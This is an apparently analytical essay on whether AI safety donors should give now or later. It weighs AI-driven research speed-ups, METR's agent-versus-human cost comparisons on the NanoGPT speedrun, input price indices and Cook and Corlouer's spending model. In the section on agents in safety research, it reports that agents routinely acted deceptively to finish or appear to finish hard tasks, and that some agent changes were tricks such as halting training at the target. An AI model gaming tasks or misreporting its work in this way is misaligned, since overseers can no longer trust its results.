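### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

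A rise that fast probably reflects a real change, but Claude's 26% share of the work is not the same as a 26% saving. If that share had simply replaced human work, the same staff could produce about 35% more (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain would be smaller if Claude mostly led extra projects that nobody would have paid a person to do, and larger if it also sped up the other 74%. The ratings are also weak evidence, because Claude models were in effect grading Claude's contribution. METR (2026) had already found, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, that a staff survey about AI's usefulness provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

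METR's own eleven-week assessment of the company examined how fast its models were improving. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. If models improve twice as fast, safety groups' evaluations go out of date in half the time, while each evaluation is also becoming more expensive.

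The 80% figure has drawn an objection that applies just as well to safety research. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, progress depends on labour and on the computing available for experiments:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Faster researchers have more ideas to test, which makes it worthwhile for the company to buy more computing for them. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the contribution of this extra computing is counted separately.

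If AI doubles what a team's researchers can do but the team's computing stays the same, its progress rises by only 46% (2^0.55). To double its progress, the team has to double its computing too. The exponents describe the development of AI models, and much safety research needs less computing. Even so, a group that buys coding agents but no extra chips may gain less than it expects.

Estimates of how much research speeds up when staff work faster differ widely. Anthropic had said that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or roughly a 40-fold speed-up of its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that a fivefold speed-up would be enough to double progress, and doubted that the staff were four times as productive.

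### Comparing an agent with a person, dollar for dollar

In July, METR (2026) proposed a more direct comparison. It plots improvement against spending, with one curve for people and another for an agent. Spending on the agent includes its experiments as well as its tokens. Its curve usually rises steeply and then flattens, because the agent finds the easy improvements quickly and then struggles to find more. The human curve rises more slowly but keeps going. The curves cross at a budget that METR calls the "expenditure horizon." A funder gets more improvement from the agent than from people only when the budget is below this amount.

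Running the agent a second time doesn't double the gain, because it tends to find the same improvements again. The best plan is usually to start with the agent and switch to a person when the next dollar would buy more improvement from the person. That point comes before the two curves of total gain against spending cross. If an agent makes an improvement for $500 that would have cost $2,500 in pay, the saving is $2,000.

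METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The contest is small, but the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted a training method called Muon that came out of it (METR, 2026).

METR concluded that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. At $150 an hour, each 1% gain cost roughly $2,500. METR left out the cost of the contestants' chips because the two interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on them in total.

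Six AI models worked alone for five days to improve on a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while a person with the same budget would have gained about 4%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, far below the roughly $250,000 of human labour in the contest so far.

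The exact horizons depend heavily on how much a 1% gain costs when people do it, and METR is very unsure of that figure.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The table also shows that the more a researcher earns, the longer it makes sense to leave a problem to an agent. METR's $150 an hour corresponds to $300,000 a year, and its evaluation staff now earn more than that.

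These results probably understate what agents can do now. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger models have come out since. METR's set-up also wasted money by giving each agent 32 chips the whole time, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. However, METR doubts that a less wasteful set-up would have found many more improvements. If agents eventually beat people at every budget, the curves won't cross. For that case, another METR note suggests dividing a person's cost by the agent's cost for the same result.

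The test's larger limitation is that nobody in it worked with an agent, as most researchers now do. A researcher and an agent together should do better than either alone, but METR's 2025 trial shows that they sometimes don't.

### Agents in safety research, and who checks them

Safety researchers already give agents a good deal of routine work. For example, agents wrote the neuron descriptions discussed earlier and another model tested them, so people didn't have to read each one. Agents are also good at reproducing published results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models reproduced results about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and scored nearly perfectly fifteen months later.

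METR's study of the speedrun shows how much checking AI-assisted research can need. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate how many hours of human work lay behind each record. METR also interviewed two contestants about six of the records, and Claude's total for those six was 37% too low. Claude estimated about seven hours for one record that had taken 40, because most of the time had gone on reading and experiments that left little trace in the code. The interviews let METR correct for this by multiplying all of Claude's estimates by 1.58, but with so few records to compare, the right multiplier could be anywhere from 1.07 to 2.62.

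The speedrun also gives a rough cost per experiment. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the training program, which comes to roughly $15 each if it spent the full $10,000. Having a person paid $150 an hour check each version for ten minutes would have cost about $16,000, more than the experiments. METR could avoid most of this checking because the contest has a score. It reran every solution reported as progress at least 40 times, then asked the contest's maintainer about the ten main changes made by the two best models. The maintainer would have accepted seven, though he called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". Those he rejected included tricks such as stopping the training as soon as it hit the target.

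Many safety questions have no simple score for measuring progress. If an agent reports that a model behaves deceptively in one experiment in twelve, someone has to read the transcripts and decide whether the cause is deception, confusion or a badly written prompt. METR found that agents can finish projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, as in finding software flaws, but do much worse when a task needs strategic judgment or a model of how an adversary thinks. Research on catching a model that works against its overseers needs both. METR also found that agents routinely acted deceptively on hard tasks to finish them or appear to finish them, so a safety group can't simply trust an agent's account of its own experiment.

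AI assistance may help researchers least with choosing what to study. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the field well. Agents may therefore make senior researchers more valuable, which would raise the pay of the people who are already hardest to hire.

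Models are also getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic tested Claude on this at difficult points in real research sessions, and it matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But choosing the next step is easier than deciding whether a project is worth doing, and a wrong decision about that can waste all the work that follows.

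If agents speed up everything except the choice of questions, a group may run more studies but learn less from each. In the example at the start, suppose two in five studies produced a useful finding before the group used the agent, so each finding cost $82,500. With the agent, findings are cheaper only if more than about 29% of studies are useful. If the share drops to a quarter, each finding costs $96,000, which is more than before, even though the group runs twice as many studies.

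### Whether independent groups get the same help

Company researchers can use new models before anyone else, and they don't pay list prices. If a company uses a model for two months before releasing it, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, its staff can delegate tasks about 1.5 times as long as outsiders can. This head start may matter less in practice, since a group needs time to learn to use any new model well.

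METR comes closest to having the same help, because AI companies give it free tokens. During its assessment of Anthropic, it used the company's tokens mainly to analyse data. Most groups have to buy their tokens, and the public models may refuse to help researchers who study hacking or biology.

The more a researcher earns, the less time an AI agent has to save them to be worth its cost. An agent that costs $3,000 a month has to save a researcher earning $10,000 a month 30% of their time, but only 9% for one earning the $33,000 a month that METR pays. Independent researchers on small grants therefore have the weakest case for paying for heavy use, although they may also have no colleagues who could do the work instead.

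Their position should improve if they can make do with last year's level of AI assistance. The price of a given level of performance is falling about 13-fold a year, so the same assistance would cost about $230 a month a year later. Researchers who keep moving to the newest model won't get that saving, and will probably spend more as they give it longer tasks.

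## Economic models of giving now or later, with a worked price index

To decide when to give, the donor with $100,000 has to combine the changes in pay, computing costs and productivity into one number and compare it with what the money could earn in the meantime.

### Calculating the index

Anyone who knows how a group divides its budget can calculate its input price index like this:

index = s₁(1 + g₁) + s₂(1 + g₂) + … + sₙ(1 + gₙ)

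Each s is an input's share of spending in the base year, and each g is the rise in its price since then.

Take an invented group that spends 75% of its budget on pay, 15% on compute and 10% on everything else. Over a year, pay rises by 15%, the price of compute by 38% and other prices by 3%:

0.75 × 1.15 + 0.15 × 1.38 + 0.10 × 1.03 = 1.17

The same inputs now cost 17% more. The rates for pay and compute are plausible, since METR's advertised salaries have risen by roughly 8% to 18% a year and contract prices for H100s rose by 38% in five months. The 3% is a guess at general inflation. Pay accounts for about 11 of the 17 percentage points because the group spends five times as much on it as on compute, even though pay rose less than half as fast.

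If each study also needs twice as much compute, the middle term doubles and the total becomes 1.38. That total measures growth in the cost of a study and is no longer a price index, because the inputs have changed.

The growth in cost per result is the growth in input costs divided by the growth in output per unit of input. If the same inputs produce five useful findings where they used to produce four, output per unit of input has risen by 25%. In the first case, this gives 1.17 ÷ 1.25 = 0.94, so each finding is 6% cheaper although every price has gone up. With twice the compute, each finding costs 10% more.

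The 25% is close to METR's uncertain estimate for the programmers who took part in both of its trials, which works out at about 22% more output per hour. But dividing the whole index by 1.25 assumes that AI tools reduce both the GPU-hours and the staff time needed for a finding. If they save only staff time, only the pay term shrinks and the index is 1.00, so the group's findings cost the same as before.

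### An evaluation group and a theorist

Published budgets rarely give spending shares in enough detail for this calculation, so the shares below are assumptions.

| | Evaluation group | Theorist | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on pay | 70% | 90% | Assumption |
| Share spent on paid model use | 20% | 2% | Assumption |
| Share spent on everything else | 10% | 8% | Assumption |
| Yearly rise in pay | 12% | 8% | METR's advertised salaries; applying them to other employers is an assumption |
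| Yearly rise in price per token | 7% | 7% | Zhu's average for models on sale |
| Yearly rise in other prices | 3% | 3% | Assumption |
| Yearly rise in output per hour of staff time | 25% | 5% | Assumption |

Counting only price changes, the index is 1.10 for the evaluation group and 1.08 for the theorist. The difference is large only when the evaluation group has to test new models, which may need five to ten times as many tokens each year. The table also includes a lower figure of 2.5, for the case where the tokens needed for a given task halve every year.

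| What the evaluation group does a year later | Cost without AI assistance | Cost with AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its tests with the cheapest model that is good enough | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Tests a current model with the same number of tokens | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| Tests the newest models with 2.5 times the tokens | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Tests the newest models with 5 times the tokens | 1.96 | 1.80 |
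| Tests the newest models with 10 times the tokens | 3.03 | 2.87 |

The 7% rise in token prices may be too high for a group that mostly tests Anthropic's models. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so customers paid about 3.4% less, or 13% less at a yearly rate. Using a 13% fall instead of a 7% rise lowers the 1.80 in the table to 1.60. The price per token would have to fall by 80% a year to cancel a fivefold yearly increase in token use.

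The theorist's cost per result grows by only 3% if AI raises output by 5%, and stops growing if AI raises output by about 8.5%. If AI doubled the theorist's output, the cost per result would fall to 0.59 on the index. Because theorists spend almost everything on pay, they have the most to gain if AI becomes good at theory and the least protection if it doesn't.

### The break-even rule

If a result costs c dollars today, a donation of D dollars buys D/c results. A donor who waits a year and earns a return of r has D(1 + r) dollars, but each result now costs c × k, where k is the growth in cost per result. Waiting buys more results only if

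1 + r > k

Based on input costs alone, a donor gets more results by waiting only if the return on the invested money exceeds the growth in cost per result. Both rates have to include inflation, so a donor who expects a 5% return after inflation, with inflation at 3%, would compare a return of about 8% with the figures above.

| Case | Return needed for waiting to win | What $100,000 buys after a year at 8%, at today's cost per result |
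|---|---|---|
| Invented group, prices only | Above 17% | $92,000 |
| Invented group, twice the compute | Above 38% | $78,000 |
| Invented group, 25% more output | Anything better than a 6% loss | $115,000 |
| Theorist with AI assistance | Above 3% | $105,000 |
| Evaluation group repeating old tests, with AI assistance | Anything better than a 25% loss | $145,000 |
| Evaluation group testing new models with 5 times the tokens, with AI assistance | Above 80% | $60,000 |

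For longer delays, the donor should calculate the cost of each input separately, because the one whose cost grows fastest takes up a larger share of the budget every year. If the evaluation group's token needs grow fivefold again in the second year, its tests will cost 6.4 times as much as they do now. The donor would have to earn a return of about 150% a year to keep up.

Under the rule, a finding in two years is worth as much as a finding now. If findings lose 20% of their value with each year of delay, waiting requires a return above 17% even if each finding gets 6% cheaper. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't. Its examples are political, such as reaching candidates and officials while they are still forming their views on AI. Most technical research doesn't have such a sharp deadline.

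*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a similar choice for an AI developer that can pause for 12 months and move its research compute to safety. Pausing earlier protects more of the models that follow, but the knowledge gained loses more of its value before the later ones arrive. In the model, waiting is better only if stronger AI models make safety research more productive and early knowledge would have faded. Even a tripling of research productivity over the period didn't change the best time to start. This is a reason for donors not to assume that better research tools alone justify a delay, although donors aren't choosing when to stop development.

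### Holding AI shares while waiting

AI companies compete hardest for researchers and chips when business is good, and their shares usually do well at the same time. A donor who waits could therefore hold AI shares to protect against rising research costs. In the invented example below, a boom and a slump are equally likely.

| | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a study that costs $100,000 now | $140,000 | $90,000 |
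| $100,000 held in AI shares becomes | $150,000 | $70,000 |
| Studies it buys | 1.07 | 0.78 |
| $100,000 invested at a steady 8% becomes | $108,000 | $108,000 |
| Studies it buys | 0.77 | 1.20 |

The AI shares have the higher average return, 10%, but buy fewer studies on average (0.92 against 0.99) because they pay off when studies are expensive. They are the better choice only if a study in a boom is worth at least 1.4 times as much as one in a slump. That is quite possible, since a boom may bring dangerous models sooner. Epoch AI says it holds semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio, so that any gains give it more money when its work matters most.

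Share prices and research costs don't always move together, though. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's shares fell sharply while H100 rental prices stayed well above the previous year's. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 when they began trading in November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Nonprofits seldom cut salaries, so a donor whose AI shares fell by 30% might still face the same research costs.

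Many of the people who may soon give the most don't need such protection, because nearly all their wealth is already in AI shares. In *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that waiting for better information no longer makes sense, because new projects will have much less time to get going by the time it arrives.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

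The break-even rule compares two dates for one donation. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates a spending schedule for a single funder that controls all the money set aside for AI risk. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Each year the funder divides its money between safety research, influence over AI developers, and savings, which earn a return.

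Research accumulates according to this equation:

yearly change in research = (spending on research)^η × (existing research)^α − λ × (existing research)

The exponent η sets how quickly extra spending in the same year loses its effect. Cook and Corlouer chose 0.3, so doubling a year's spending adds only 23% more research (2^0.3 = 1.23). The exponent α determines whether existing research makes new research cheaper or more expensive. They set it to zero because they thought the arguments on each side roughly balanced. The last term makes research go out of date at about 3% a year.

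Influence follows a similar equation but fades much faster, losing half its value in under three years. It also gets more expensive as more groups compete for it. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that a dollar would eventually buy 2% as much.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, on which extra preparation helps most in the middle and little at either end. The model weights each year's chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, and a computer searches for the schedule with the highest total. These are the recommended average rates of spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital per year:

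| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

Ranges appear where the article gives more than one figure. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were spending at most 3% a year, should spend at least 5% and in some cases up to 35%.

Much of this advice follows from the value of η. If a funder saves its budget one year and spends double the next, it gets 1.23 units of research instead of 2, before counting the return on its savings. In the model, a funder therefore does better by spreading its spending over many years. This doesn't apply to the donor with $100,000, whose gift is too small to change how much research the field gets for its next dollar.

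In the model, the cost of research can depend on how much research already exists, though by default it doesn't, and no term represents pay or chip rents. Cook and Corlouer mention that a user could make research cheaper over time to represent help from AI. A user could add rising costs in the same way, by dividing each year's research spending by the growth in cost per result. With η at 0.3, a 17% rise in costs would reduce the research a given budget adds in a year by about 5%, and an 80% rise would reduce it by 16%. Rising costs matter less here than in the break-even rule because the model already assumes steeply diminishing returns to each year's spending.

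The exact percentages deserve little weight. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, but sometimes only that long. In a version that draws nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, the best constant rate was only 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook and Corlouer also assumed that donors' capital was growing by 20% a year. More than half of the $32.3 billion they started from belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who later went to prison for fraud.

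Cook and Corlouer built a second model, in which the funder first accumulates people, skills and trust and later uses them up in a final push. In every case they ran, the most intense spending began after the most likely date for AGI. They explained that the funder's resources were still growing faster than the chance of AGI was falling. A reader of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought this result was so counterintuitive that it might count against the model, and that the 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes was far too high.

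### What investments earn and what late money can buy

Simpler models also give very different rates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommends spending 5% a year for the first decade if AGI is about ten years away. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) recommends starting at around 20% of initial wealth, given a median of seven years until money stops mattering.

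Under Dickens's method, a donor who knew the date was five years away would give 20% of the original sum each year, and one who knew it was ten years away would give 10%. A donor who thinks the two equally likely can put half the money into each plan, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for five more. The full model does this for every possible date. It ignores investment returns and changes in the cost of research, so it covers only part of the donor's question.

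A commenter objected that funds specialising in AI had done so well that investors could reasonably expect returns of 50% to 100% a year. Dickens, who usually assumes 5% after inflation, replied that a few excellent years are not evidence that more will follow. He cited research showing that stocks that had done very well over three to five years tended to do worse than the market afterwards. A 50% return would exceed the 17% and 38% increases in the invented case, but not the 80% increase for testing new models.

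In the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggested that a philanthropist might plausibly multiply invested money by 10 to 100. A tenfold gain would mean a return of 58% a year over five years or 26% a year over ten. They also expected AI workers to remove the hiring bottleneck, so the money would buy more research just when donors had the most to spend. MacAskill worried that this would fail if donors have to learn from real-world experience, which AI can't speed up. Both thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors.

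Cook and Corlouer's assumptions, by contrast, make late money less valuable. They allowed for a warning shortly before AGI arrives, but assumed that only a few researchers, perhaps all inside one company, would have the access needed for useful work. Doubling research spending in that period adds less than 4% in their model. Whether late money is nearly worthless or unusually powerful depends on whether outsiders can use the best AI systems at that point, and companies currently get their own AI models before anyone else.

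Carol N wrote that MacAskill would have a large donor give about 5% of the budget before the end of 2029, and proposed 30% to 50% instead, partly because other donors also hold AI shares. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of this year's philanthropic funding, but if everyone's investments grow tenfold before they give, the donor's $10 billion might be 1% of funding that totals a trillion dollars a year.

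This argument assumes that a donor's effect is proportional to their share of the total, so a total of a trillion dollars would achieve no more than a total of two billion. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, larger budgets achieve more, but the donor's $10 billion would still add only about a tenth as much research as $1 billion does now. A trillion dollars is a very high figure, though, since Americans gave $617 billion to all charities in 2025, according to a count that Canelakes cites.

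Carol N also attributed the disagreement to the two sides' different goals for the money. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so spending money to influence which of them happens could be worth more than spending it to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe has less reason to save, because the catastrophe might happen before they spend the money.

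### Whether large funders have already settled the timing

Some donors argue that timing shouldn't matter to someone with $100,000, because a large funder can move money between years. If the funder thought an extra dollar would do more good in 2026 than in 2028, after accounting for rising costs, it would spend more in 2026 until that was no longer true. If costs grow by 17% a year and investments return 8%, a saved dollar buys about 8% less research a year later. The funder should therefore keep making grants this year until the last one funds research about 8% less valuable than next year's last grant would. After that, a small donor gains nothing by choosing one year over the other.

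The usual reply is that large funders can't spend as fast as they would like because they lack staff to find and assess projects. Coefficient Giving had only three grant investigators on its technical safety team in late 2025, and its giving to technical safety research rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. One of its staff reported that the impact per dollar stayed about the same as the grants grew. If $40 million had been the right amount, the next $100 million should have gone to noticeably weaker projects. The report is the funder's own judgment of its grants, but it fits the staffing explanation better than the idea that spending was already at the right level.

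A funder may have too few grantmakers, even though the equalisation argument implies that it should have kept hiring until extra staff were no longer worth their cost. Good grantmakers take time to find and train, and plans made a year ago can't reflect money that nobody then expected. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that the organisation might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster as other donors' wealth increased (quoted in Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

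A small donor can take advantage of this only by doing some of the work the large funder has no time for. Giving $100,000 to a funder with too few staff lengthens its queue. Paying for a good project that the funder hasn't assessed, or can't support for legal or political reasons, may be worth much more this year than after the funder has caught up.

### When donations raise the price of research

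So far, prices have risen for reasons unrelated to donors. But large donations can themselves raise the cost of research if they go to a small number of people.

Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company recorded an expense of more than $660 million for this in the six months to March 2026. Nolan reported that it recorded another $2 billion in the third quarter. About half the staff take part. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matches at $95 a share.

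For employees who qualify, the match matters far more than the break-even rule, because a three-for-one match immediately turns $100,000 into $400,000. But the match rewards committing shares to charity, and the charity may not spend the money for years. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They can also use donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity and have no deadline for paying it out.

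Nobody knows how much of this money will go to safety research, since employees also care about causes such as global health and animal welfare. If a tenth of the $76 billion went to safety research over ten years, that would be $760 million a year, more than five times what Coefficient Giving gave to technical safety work in 2025.

What that would do to pay depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage increase in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%. With an elasticity of ε, the number of researchers is proportional to pay^ε. If total spending on pay doubles, then

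pay × number of researchers = 2, so pay rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1 + ε))

The table compares a field where researchers are scarce with one where higher pay attracts many more. The last row uses the invented group that spends 75% of its budget on pay, and assumes other prices stay the same.

| When spending on pay doubles | Scarce researchers (ε = 0.25) | Plentiful researchers (ε = 3) |
|---|---|---|
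| Pay | +74% | +19% |
| Number of researchers | +15% | +68% |
| Share of the new money that goes to existing researchers as raises | 74% | 19% |
| Input price index | 1.56 | 1.14 |

In the first case, the donor's $100,000 would buy 36% less research than before. In the second, it would buy 12% less, but the field as a whole would be much larger.

Experienced safety researchers are probably closer to the first case, at least for a few years, because nobody can train a senior researcher in months. Ordinary engineers and chips are closer to the second. Nonprofits hire engineers from a large labour market in which Anthropic alone spent $1.7 billion on staff in one quarter, so an extra $760 million a year would hardly change what engineers earn. Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, so no plausible amount of safety research would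 affect chip rents much.

Recent grants and salaries give some sign that the supply of researchers can grow with funding. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, while METR's advertised pay rose by at most about 18% a year. But grants often cover several years and pay for more than salaries, and METR may have got fewer good applicants than it wanted at those salaries.

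If most of the new money arrives after spring 2027, a group that hires before then faces less competition for senior people. It can also use the time to train junior researchers to supervise, which would let the field absorb later donations with smaller pay rises. A donor who waits two years and earns 8% a year would have about 17% more money. That would cover slightly more than the whole price rise in the plentiful case, but less than a third of the rise in the scarce case.
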